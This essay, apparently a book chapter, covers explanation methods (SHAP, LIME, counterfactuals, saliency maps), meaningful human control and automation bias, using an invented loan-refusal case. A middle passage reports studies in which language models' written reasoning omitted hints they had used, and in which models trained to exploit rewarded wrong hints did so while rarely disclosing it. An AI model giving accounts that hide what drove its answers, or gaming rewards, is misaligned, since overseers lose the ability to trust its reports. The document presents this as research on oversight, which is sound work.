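The contributions add up to −0.85, which is the difference between her score of −0.3 and the average of 0.55. The missed payment accounts for slightly more than half of that difference.

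Lundberg and Lee proved that only this formula shares out a score by addition while meeting three conditions. The shares must add up to the actual score, a missing fact must get no share, and a fact's share must not fall if the model changes so that the fact counts for more. The proof is a good reason to prefer SHAP to an ad hoc formula, but it does not determine what *v* should be. Somebody still has to decide what it means not to know a fact, and therefore whom to compare the applicant with. Her missed payment contributes −0.9 if we compare her with people who have never missed one, but nothing if we compare her with people who have missed exactly one.

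The facts may also be related. If people with missed payments tend to earn less, learning about the missed payment changes the income we should expect her to have, and *v* can either account for this change or ignore it. The two versions generally give different shares. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey these methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that none is free of such assumptions. They want anyone who publishes an attribution to state the assumptions behind it.

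The order does matter in the small network with two hidden units. Compared with a single applicant who is average in every respect, our applicant loses 0.75 for the missed payment if we reveal it before her years at the address, and 0.90 if we reveal it afterwards. SHAP averages these to −0.825. Income contributes −0.20 and years at the address −0.125. The three contributions add up to the difference between the average applicant's 0.45 and our applicant's −0.7.

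Such an answer can be tested by using the shares to predict what the model will do and then running the model. Checking that the shares add up is not enough, because the formula guarantees that they will. Consider another applicant with the same income and address but two missed payments. SHAP gives her income a contribution of −0.10, so she might well conclude that earning more would help. But earning £10,000 more would leave her score unchanged, because the model's first hidden unit is off for her. The −0.10 comes from imaginary versions of her with fewer missed payments, for whom income does affect the score.

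In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that, for models as flexible as neural networks, SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing when people use them to infer how the model behaves, even when calculated correctly. Such inferences include how someone could get a different result and whether the model relies on something irrelevant. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly with different inputs, which can work better.

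LIME, an older method, comes closer to this. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) presented it in *Why Should I Trust You?*. The program makes many altered copies of the case, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, in which the copies closest to the original count most. It looks for the explanation *g* that minimises

*L*(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*)

where *L* measures how badly *g* matches the model *f* near the case, π says how near a copy must be to count, and Ω penalises complicated explanations.

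Both hidden units are on for our applicant. If LIME's copies are close enough to hers to keep both units on, LIME gives a weight of −1.8 per missed payment. SHAP gave the missed payment a share of −0.825, and deleting it would raise her score by 1.4. All three figures are correct. The first describes the effect of a very small change, the second compares her with the average applicant, and the third gives the effect of the correction she wants.

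LIME's answer can be false because the fitted sum may match the model badly, even near the case. The quality of the match is easy to measure, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing it to users. LIME also makes its copies of the case at random, so two runs can give different answers. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty in LIME's explanations.

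### What would have changed the decision?

Most people who are refused a loan probably care less about how much each factor contributed to their score than about what would have got them the loan. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed giving people counterfactual explanations, which state what would have had to differ in the input for the decision to change. In their example, a lender refuses a person on an income of £30,000 but would have accepted them on £45,000.

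Many changes would turn a refusal into an approval, so they look for the smallest. If *x* is the applicant's file and *y*′ is the score she needs, the program searches for an altered file *x*′ that minimises

λ (*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

The first term penalises files that miss the required score, and the program raises λ until the miss is small enough. The second is the distance between the two files:

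*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much fact *k* typically varies between people. Dividing by it stops a change of £1,000 in income from counting as much as a change of 1,000 years at an address. Adding up absolute differences rather than squared ones tends to produce answers that change only one or two facts.

Our applicant's weighted sum is −0.3, and she needs 0. Each extra £1,000 of income adds 0.04, so she needs another £7,500, for an income of £37,500. Three more years at her address would also be enough. If incomes typically vary by £10,000 and years at an address by two, the distance is 0.75 for the change in income and 1.5 for the change in years, and any mixture of the two has a greater distance than income alone. The lender would therefore tell her that an income of £37,500 would have brought approval.

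Missed payments are harder to handle. Two-thirds of a missed payment would satisfy the arithmetic, but nobody can have that. Wachter and colleagues had the same problem when they trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. Their search proposed fractional and negative values for race until they restricted it to the two values in the data. Our applicant's missed payments would have to fall from one to none, which takes her to +0.6. But if more than half of all applicants have no missed payments, the MAD for missed payments is zero and the formula divides by zero. Somebody at the lender then has to make up a figure to divide by, and that figure may determine whether the applicant is told about the missed payment.

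A counterfactual is much easier to check than an attribution. The lender enters £37,500, changes nothing else and runs the model once, and if the result is still a refusal, the explanation was false.

However, a counterfactual that is true of one model may be false of another. On the small network she would need £47,500, and no number of years at her address would be enough. Both models refuse her, but she would get different advice from each. The missed payment's attribution also differs between models, at −0.45 and −0.825. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that SHAP can give different attributions even for models that make the same predictions.

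Counterfactuals also reveal only some of what a decision depends on. For two black students in the law-school test, the smallest change that produced an average predicted grade changed their race to white and raised their exam scores. That is good evidence that the predictions depended on race. But as Wachter and colleagues point out, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant. A lender could truthfully give every applicant a counterfactual about income without mentioning other factors that affected the decision.

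### True explanations of a false record

SHAP and the counterfactual are both right about the decision to refuse the applicant. The weighted sum took 0.45 off her score for the recorded missed payment, relative to the average applicant, and would have approved her at £37,500. Neither answer reveals the clerk's mistake, because both are calculated from the file and would be the same if she had actually missed the payment.

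The advice about income is arguably worse than nothing. It could lead her to try to earn another £7,500 when the lender only needs to correct one entry, and she may accept it because it is true and sounds helpful. Wachter and colleagues wanted counterfactuals to help people check their own data for errors, and one would do so here: "with no missed payments, you would have been approved." The SHAP table would also help, since it lists the entry. Either way, she would spot the error because she knows she has always paid, so the lender must show her the entry. This is a strong reason to give people several counterfactuals, as Wachter and colleagues recommend, rather than only the nearest one.

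Neither method would help her if the false entries were in past borrowers' records, because she could not recognise them.

### When explanations disagree

Researchers have measured how often different explanation methods disagree about the same decision. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

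The researchers then applied six methods to four datasets. The methods were LIME, a version of SHAP, and four that use gradients, which measure how much the output changes when an input changes very slightly. One test used a neural network trained to reproduce COMPAS risk ratings from seven facts about each of 4,937 defendants. For ten of the 15 possible pairs of methods, the two methods ranked the seven facts in broadly opposite orders for several defendants. Chance is unlikely to explain much of the disagreement, because the researchers used large samples for the methods that rely on random sampling.

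The methods disagreed more about a network that sorted news articles by topic. Among the most important words in each article, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten. The strongest and weakest agreement both occurred on images. LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both divided the picture into large patches, while two of the gradient methods, which scored individual pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

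Some of this disagreement is harmless, because LIME and SHAP can give different figures for the same missed payment and both be right. The data scientists said that raw values from different methods were not comparable, but they expected the methods at least to agree on which facts mattered most and in which direction. Even that may be too much to expect, because the methods compare the case with different things.

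Explanation methods can disagree about the same decision and, more worryingly, people often don't know how to choose between them. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to about 25 researchers and engineers and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. When the explanations disagreed, they chose the SHAP method about two-thirds of the time. It is reasonable to try a popular method first, but its popularity is not evidence that it explains a particular decision correctly.

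*XALIGN* (2026) compared two versions of SHAP with LIME on problems that included German credit records, and found that the methods do not always agree even on whether a fact counts for or against a person. It suggests that they may disagree where facts interact, data are sparse, or the model's behaviour changes abruptly. Agreement between methods is some reassurance but not proof, because several methods can make the same mistake.

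*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports the effect of replacing exact numbers, such as incomes, with bands. The predicted result changed for at most 5.8 per cent of cases. In some tests, however, up to 94 per cent of cases kept the same prediction but had a large change in their SHAP values. The ranking of the facts by importance hardly changed. A lender could therefore be more confident telling an applicant that missed payments mattered most than that they took 0.45 off her score. The study did not test whether changes of this size would affect the decisions of people who read the explanations.

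### Testing saliency maps

When a network processes an image, the usual form of attribution is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered. People tend to judge these maps by eye. If a network labels an image "bird" and the map highlights the bird, the explanation looks right.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this habit in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They reasoned that an explanation of what a network has learned must change if that learning is erased. They replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output downwards, and drew a new map at each stage until nothing the networks had learned was left.

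Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed as they should, but those from Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM hardly changed. A third group was harder to judge. Maps from integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird after several stages of randomisation, so a viewer could easily have missed that the pattern of positive and negative values had gone almost as soon as the researchers randomised the top layers.

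For a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training images and trained new networks. These networks memorised the false labels, reaching over 95 per cent accuracy on the training images, but did no better than chance on new images. Guided BackProp still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. The researchers noticed that such maps resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in an image without using the network at all. A doctor who saw a tumour outlined on such a map might trust the diagnosis more, though the map would look much the same if the network had not learned to recognise tumours.

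Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of images had affected the result. If a digit is the only thing in a picture, even an untrained network may respond mainly to the digit, and a good method would then give similar maps before and after training. So they built tasks where the right map was known in advance. In one, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and used only one to determine the label. Before training on this task, Guided BackProp highlighted both photographs. After training, both Guided BackProp and plain gradients highlighted only the espresso.

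This correction is fair, and it shows that Guided BackProp can respond to what a network has learned, so the original result does not justify dismissing the method altogether. Judging maps by eye is still unreliable, because Adebayo and colleagues' networks with random weights produced convincing pictures. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) supports the other half of the original finding, that methods which leave the gradients unmodified do respond when researchers randomise the weights. Yona and Greenfeld accept the principle behind the tests, but think the tests may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. A map that passes depends on the network in some way, but this does not show why the network made a particular diagnosis.

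### Inside the network

All these methods can leave a network's internal calculations unexplained. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what those calculations do. They look for the internal quantities that carried the information that led to an answer, and they test a proposed explanation by altering those quantities and checking whether the answer changes as predicted.

This is easy in the small loan network. If we set *h*₂ to zero, our applicant's score rises from −0.7 to −0.2, so this unit accounts for 0.5 points of her shortfall but does not explain the refusal by itself.

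Large networks need more elaborate experiments. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues studied how language models recall facts, such as the city in which a landmark stands. They disturbed the model's internal values until it could no longer give the right answer, then restored the original values one place at a time to see which restorations brought the answer back. They concluded that certain middle layers stored the facts and that engineers should edit those layers to change them. The following year, Peter Hase and colleagues found that the places this method identified were a poor guide to where edits worked best. Restoring the values affected the answer, but this did not establish where the model stored the fact.

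In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced chains of intermediate steps in one of its Claude models. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model internally represented "Texas" before it produced "Austin". When the researchers replaced the internal pattern for Texas with the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence than a plausible picture, because the researchers changed the supposed reason and the answer changed as expected.

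However, the researchers said the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even short prompts could take hours of human work. A bank could justify that effort for a fault that affects thousands of customers, but hardly for every customer complaint.

### A language model's own account

Suppose the lender uses a language model to read applications and recommend decisions. Many such models write out their reasoning in plain English before they answer. This doesn't necessarily solve Stringer's problem, because the model produces that text in much the same way as any other, and the reasoning need not describe the calculation behind the answer.

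Anthropic traced how one of its models added 36 and 59. The model combined two calculations, one that estimated the total and one that worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. The answer was correct, but the explanation described a different method from the one the model had used.

In a separate 2025 study, Anthropic researchers measured how often models' written reasoning mentions a hint they have used. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, it had probably used the hint, and the researchers checked whether its reasoning said so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25 per cent of these cases, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in about 39 per cent. Claude's reasoning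 was longer on average when it left out the hint than when it mentioned it.

The researchers also trained models on tasks where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. The models learned to exploit the hint in more than 99 per cent of cases, but in five of the six tasks they mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

The experiments are limited because a hint that gives away the answer leaves a model nothing to work out, and so little need to write about the hint. Written reasoning may be a better guide in long problems where the model needs the earlier steps to reach the later ones. Both models are also old, so their percentages may not hold for newer systems. Still, the experiments show that a fluent account can leave out what changed the answer, and a reader cannot tell this from the text.

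The lender can apply the same test. If the model gives a missed payment as its reason for refusing an applicant, staff can remove the missed payment from her record and run the model again, several times if its answers vary. If it still refuses her, the stated reason was at best incomplete. Staff should also change facts that the reasoning never mentions, such as her name or postcode, because an omission is harder to notice than a false statement.

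### Debugging, courts and the people affected

Cotton-Barratt asked the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee to whom a system is transparent. We also need to ask what that person must do with the explanation.

An engineer wants to find faults that will recur, and a rough method is good enough if it suggests where to look. Attributions for many cases can help. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a program that sorted online messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. The word appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. Neither a single wrong answer nor the accuracy figure would have revealed this. An engineer can then confirm the suspicion by removing the headers and retraining. If a fault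 is serious and the model is too large for this to be enough, studying the model's internal workings is worth the effort.

A court needs an account that the other side can test. SHAP values are poorly suited to this because each side's expert could choose a different comparison and get a different figure without making an error. If the lender has kept the model and the file as they were on the day of the decision, both experts should get the same result when they rerun the model with one fact changed. The rerun can show that a false entry made the difference, or that the decision depended on race. It cannot show that the decision was fair in every other respect, and comparing how many people were treated is a better way to look for systematic bias. It is also better to check a language model's written reasons with a rerun than to treat them as testimony.

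The person affected needs to know what the lender believed about her and which of those beliefs, if different, would have changed the result. A complete copy of the inputs and several counterfactuals serve her best. Some of the counterfactuals should cover things she can't change, because she needs to see any entry about something she never did. Our applicant would be told that either an income of £37,500 or a record with no missed payments would have led to approval.

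## Does a human reviewer keep control of the decision?

Suppose the lender now has a loan officer review every refusal before it goes out. She has the applicant's file, the score and perhaps a list of what counted against the applicant. Whether she controls the decision depends on what the lender allows her to do and whether she can tell a wrong refusal from a right one.

### Advising, approving, intervening and setting limits

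People can have different roles in decisions made with the same software. A loan officer who decides with advice reads the application, looks at the software's score and makes up her own mind. An officer who must approve receives a decision the software has already made, and her signature puts it into effect. Both are "in the loop" because nothing happens until they act. An officer who may intervene is "on the loop". The decision letters go out automatically, but she can stop one if she notices something wrong. A manager who only sets limits might let the software lend up to £5,000 to anyone over 21 and never see an application.

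One of these jobs can turn into another without anyone changing the rules. An officer who is supposed to decide with advice but has only ninety seconds per file will probably be approving decisions by the end of her first week. A supervisor of high-frequency trading has the power to intervene, but nobody is fast enough to use it, as Wood and Rebera (2026) point out in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*.

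Wood and Rebera also give an example of review that works. A security system flags an unarmed man as a threat, for reasons its users could not have predicted. A guard watches the video, sees that the man has no weapon and does nothing. If the same software had controlled an autonomous weapon, it might have killed him. The guard did not need to know why the system was wrong, because she could see on the video that it was. Our loan officer cannot spot the error this way, because she has only the file that the software used. It includes somebody else's missed payment, so she would probably refuse the applicant too.

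In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) propose giving software less authority as the risk rises. Software could decide routine matters alone, propose decisions under supervision where the risk is moderate, and only support a human decision-maker where the risk is high. This is a sensible way to ration people's attention, but experiments on doctors show that people given the final say do not always use it.

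### Why Moyes asked for "meaningful" control

The Ministry of Defence had promised that British weapons would always be under "human control". In May 2016 Tania Mathias asked Richard Moyes why Article 36 wanted to add the word "meaningful". He told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that nobody can treat human control as self-evident when the technology is complicated. He compared three commanders. One picks out a single object, and another releases a weapon over a wide area for a long time. Between these two, the third names a type of object and an area, and the weapon strikes anything of that type it finds there.

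A person starts all three attacks, so the Ministry could have said that all three were under human control. The attacks differ in how much the commander has decided beforehand. Moyes openly said that "meaningful human control" was a political device for getting governments to discuss where the threshold should lie. His organisation had listed some of the relevant factors, including whether the weapon is reliable and predictable, whether people can see how it works, what the commander knows about the area, and who is accountable for the result. Understanding the machine is only part of this list, since a commander might know the software thoroughly and still not know that a school has reopened in the target area.

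Moyes also worried about how much a single judgement has to cover. The law of war requires commanders to judge whether an attack is proportionate. If one "attack" can include strikes across several towns, the commander makes that judgement once, at the start, before anyone knows the circumstances of each strike. Similarly, a bank manager who approves a lending policy in January does so without knowing the circumstances of someone who applies in November.

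Armed forces have often required only that an operator be somewhere in the "kill chain". *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* describes the objection that this requirement is far too loose, because the operator usually has little time and incomplete information. Giving her complete information would take so long that there would be little point in using the machine.

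### Tracking reasons and tracing responsibility

Moyes left the definition of meaningful human control to governments. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions that any system under such control must satisfy.

They call one condition tracking, which requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances and to the facts on which those reasons depend. They adapt the idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which holds that a person knows something only if she would not have believed it had it been false. Besides giving the right answer, then, the system must be one whose answer would have changed to match if the relevant facts had been different.

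One example is a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It classified new pictures correctly, but it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

The decision to refuse our applicant fails the same test. The lender penalises missed payments because people who miss them often default, so the software's decision should have depended on whether she had missed one. She had not, but the software refused her anyway because it was responding to a clerk's entry. It worked as its designers intended, yet in her case it did not track the lender's reason.

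The other condition is tracing. Somebody involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and must also understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven insist that one person must have both kinds of understanding. They imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody in this chain meets the condition, even though every position is filled. A bank that buys its software from a specialist firm could easily end up in the same situation.

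That person does not have to be at the controls. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely when he crashes, but he is still responsible because he decided to drink. Likewise, a commander who properly understands a weapon when deploying it may keep meaningful control without approving each strike. On this account, human sign-off on every decision is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. A decision under human control can also be wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is in control of it and therefore guilty.

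The theory is less helpful about whose reasons the system should track. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a later distinction between reasons close to an action, such as the intention to send this draft, and more distant ones. It notes that a system may follow the close reasons perfectly while failing the distant ones. For example, a loan officer wants to clear her queue by five o'clock, and the lender wants to lend to people who will repay. A screen that lets her confirm forty refusals with one click serves her immediate purpose but may not serve the lender's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people may disagree about which reasons are relevant, and that somebody must decide how much responsiveness is enough. An organisation that applies their conditions must therefore settle both questions itself.

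### The arithmetic of review

Even a careful officer with full authority may make very little difference, as another invented example shows. The lender's software decides 1,000 applications and gets 50 wrong. The officer reviews them all, with these results:

| | Software was wrong | Software was right |
|---|---|---|
| Officer overturns it | 20 | 19 |
| Officer lets it stand | 30 | 931 |

The reviewer corrects 20 errors and introduces 19 new ones, so the lender ends up with 49 errors instead of 50. If she spends ten minutes on each file, the review takes about 167 hours and reduces the total by one error.

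The officer is not obviously bad at her job. She lets 98 per cent of the correct decisions stand and catches 40 per cent of the errors. Her difficulty is that there are 19 correct decisions for every wrong one, so even a small tendency to overturn correct decisions does a lot of damage. If the software is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and she overturns a share *c* of its wrong decisions and a share *f* of its right ones, the share of wrong decisions after her review is

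*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

This is lower than *e* only if *c*/*f* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*. In this example, the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one, and she is 20 times as likely.

If the engineers improve the software so that it makes only 40 errors, the same officer with the same habits catches 16 of them but overturns about 19 correct decisions. That leaves about 43 errors, so her review now does slightly more harm than good. If the software had made 200 errors, she would have cut them to 136. Review by an officer like this is most useful when the software is bad.

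A loan officer can be busy, conscientious and formally in charge while hardly changing how often the lender is wrong. If she overturns the system's rejection of 20 good customers and of 19 applicants whose loans will fail, she reduces the number of errors by only one. This count treats all errors as equal, however, and the lender may dislike the result while the customers are delighted.

To do better, she has to know which of her doubts to trust. Suppose that for 15 of her 39 changes she had a document that contradicted the file, such as a bank statement showing that the applicant had paid, and that 14 of those changes were right. The other 24 were hunches, and only six were right. If she had acted only on the documents, the errors would have fallen to 37. She therefore needs evidence that the software did not have, so she must also know what it had. It would also help to know which kinds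 of cases the software tends to get wrong and how her earlier changes turned out.

That last item is hard to get. If she overturns a refusal, the lender will eventually learn whether the customer repays, but if she overturns an approval, there is no loan and nobody finds out whether she was right. Likewise, nobody learns whether the applicant Adrian Weller describes, whom the bank turned away for lack of data, would have repaid.

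### Doctors who follow wrong advice

Unlike the invented officer, who makes up her own mind, real reviewers often move towards the machine's answer even when other evidence shows it is wrong. This tendency is called automation bias.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured this bias in 27 radiologists. They read 50 mammograms and assigned each to a standard category for how suspicious it looked. A supposed AI system suggested a category each time. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

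| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If these rates apply to the last 40 mammograms, an inexperienced radiologist rated about 25 correctly and a very experienced one about 28 or 29, compared with 28 for the supposed system. The radiologists had the images and full authority to disagree with the system, but even the best group barely improved on it.

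The experiment did not measure how the doctors would have done without suggestions. Its figures are also not estimates of error rates in hospitals, because the suggestions were simulated and few hospitals would keep an AI product that was wrong 12 times in 40. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, considers the experiment strong on its own terms but makes the same point about the simulated system. The review also raises the plausible concern that fluent, confident text from language models makes automation bias worse, though the studies it found had not tested this directly.

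Experience may protect doctors better in some tasks. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a study in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it was 19 both times. With so few readers, this is weak evidence about experts in general, but unlike the mammography figures, it compares the same people with and without the AI's advice.

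Dratsch suggested remedies to RSNA, the radiologists' society that publishes the journal. A system could show how probable each of its answers is, its users could learn how it reaches them, and hospitals could make sure doctors feel accountable for their decisions. Showing probabilities seems the most promising, because it would direct a doctor's attention to the doubtful cases, provided the probabilities are accurate. Feeling accountable may make a doctor try harder, but it would not give her any missing information.

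### Does using AI make reviewers worse?

A reviewer's independence also depends on skills that she may stop practising. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In August 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues reported that after Polish clinics introduced AI, doctors working without it found at least one adenoma in 22.4 per cent of examinations, down from 28.4 per cent before its introduction. According to Fortune (2025), the result surprised Romańczyk, who suspected that over-reliance on AI was partly responsible.

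This observational study compared two periods, so something else may have changed between them, such as the mix of patients or the workload. Later evidence is more reassuring. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors across 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found a polyp, or growth, of at least 5 millimetres.

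| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more while they had the software. After adjusting for differences between individual doctors, the researchers found that this improvement disappeared once the software was removed. The experienced doctors showed no significant change at any stage. The trial therefore found neither a loss of skill nor the lasting gain that the researchers had expected.

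It does not refute the Polish study. The margin of error for the experienced doctors allows for a fall from about 28 per cent to about 23, nearly as large as the Polish one, and three of the inexperienced doctors carried out 25 or fewer examinations in the last stage. Doctors may also learn from the software. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, studied six doctors and concluded that those who had trained with AI did better colonoscopies later. Loss of skill is therefore possible but not established. A hospital that relies on its doctors to catch the software's mistakes could reasonably have them work without it occasionally and check the results.

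### When people and machines do better together

Some of the better evidence for combining people and machines comes from the same field. The review *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that in randomised trials doctors with AI consistently found more adenomas and missed fewer, especially very small ones. They also removed 39 per cent more hyperplastic polyps, which rarely matter, so some patients had a needless procedure. Nobody yet knows whether finding more tiny adenomas saves lives, and Pedersen and colleagues note that more recent studies of everyday practice have cast doubt on the benefit.

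The division of labour probably explains much of the success. The colonoscopy software points to a place where the doctor might not have looked, and she can then bring the camera closer and judge for herself. In Dratsch's experiment, the radiologists instead received an answer to the question they had to decide. The consequences of errors matter too. Doctors follow some of the software's false alarms, but removing a harmless polyp is much less serious than missing a dangerous one. The Norwegian results suggest that the doctor's ability also matters, since only the inexperienced doctors gained.

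In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This is consistent with the loan officer calculation, since a reviewer who is better at the task than the machine can usually also tell when it is wrong, while a less accurate reviewer has to guess.

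This finding is awkward for people who propose human review as a safeguard for very capable systems. Organisations often buy software because it is more accurate than their staff, and that is when staff with the same information are least likely to improve on it.

### Durham's custody officers

Durham Constabulary's HART was a British example of software that only advised. It sorted suspects into those likely to commit a serious offence in the next two years, those likely to commit only a less serious one, and those unlikely to offend at all. Suspects in the middle group could be eligible for Checkpoint, a programme that let them avoid prosecution if they kept to certain conditions.

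When the developers tested HART on suspects from a later year than its training data, it reportedly put about 63 per cent of them in the right group. The developers had made it cautious because they thought it worse to mistake a dangerous suspect for a safe one than the reverse. Many of its errors were therefore likely to be overestimates of risk, which could keep a suspect out of Checkpoint.

An officer who knew this had good reason to question a high rating, particularly if he also knew something not among HART's 34 predictors, such as that the suspect had just found a job. But the figure of 63 per cent is for HART alone. The officers' formal freedom to disagree does not show whether they controlled the outcome in any useful sense. To find that out, the force would have had to record each forecast, the officer's response and what the suspect did next, and then check whether the officers'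 departures from HART made the decisions better or worse.

The Durham police force has since stopped using HART, reportedly because of the resources needed to update and properly oversee it.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union has tried to write the conditions for useful review into law. Article 14 of its AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in credit, recruitment and policing, though the duty does not yet apply. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, spot malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They should also remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with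 the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them.

This is a much better description of control than "a human in the loop", and it covers several of the things Moyes listed, but it mostly concerns what overseers are able to do. Even if a provider supplied a clear manual, a stop button and a warning about automation bias, the warning might not remove the bias, and the overseers could still miss most of the errors.

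Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each person would miss 60 per cent of false matches, two people judging independently would both miss only 36 per cent, but they would still miss 60 per cent if the second simply agreed with the first.

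### Can oversight make a bad system respectable?

Ben Green, an American researcher on public policy and technology, thinks such rules can do harm. In work published in 2022, he examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that these policies depend on people noticing and correcting an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence suggests they mostly cannot do. The promise of oversight then makes it easier for a government to adopt a flawed or controversial system, because it can answer every objection by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. That official may also get the blame when something goes wrong. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues support the AI Act but share part of this concern. In *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), they warn that overseers without adequate training, competence or authority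 could be worse than none, because they give the system false legitimacy.

The natural objection is that Green's evidence is about bad review. Few people would expect an official to catch errors with two minutes per case and only the software's own file. She may do much better with training, enough time and independent evidence, and if someone monitors how often she overrules the software. The examples of the guard with the video and the loan officer with the bank statement both support this.

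The reply is right about what makes review work, but counting how often an officer overrules the software is not enough to monitor it. An officer who never overrules the software is probably accepting its decisions without checking them. Our loan officer overruled it in 3.9 per cent of cases, which looks healthy, but removed only one error. The lender would learn more by adding files with known errors to her queue, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into baggage scans. It would then know how many of these errors she catches, including the kind that would otherwise go undetected.

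Green proposes that a government body should have to produce evidence that its form of oversight works before it adopts the algorithm. People who believe in human review have little reason to object, because a test like the lender's would supply the evidence. If the reviewers fail the test, the body can give them more time or better information, or replace the software with something they can check. If neither is possible, it should not tell the public that its reviewers are in control.

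## How have wrong decisions been traced in practice?

When a reviewer misses an error, investigators may still find its cause later. Aviation does this better than most industries. In 2016, Philip Nelson told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that people are comfortable about flying partly because a proper investigation follows every accident. Winfield asked the committee whether driverless cars should have an equivalent of the Air Accidents Investigation Branch, the British body that examines crashes. The committee quoted both men in its report that October, but the commission it recommended was not meant to investigate accidents.

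### What an accident investigator does

Under international rules, air accident investigators work to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. They are independent of the airline and the manufacturer, can demand evidence, and publish their findings with recommendations. Leaving blame to the courts makes it easier for a pilot or an engineer to admit a mistake.

The methods of air-accident investigation only partly suit learned systems. An investigator who finds a cracked engine part knows what the part was for and can compare it with a sound one. A neural network that misreads a scan has no broken part, because every weight is as training left it. Airliner crashes are also rare enough for investigators to take a year over each one, which a bank can't do for every application it refuses. But every copy of a program has the same faults, so one thorough investigation may help correct many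 decisions.

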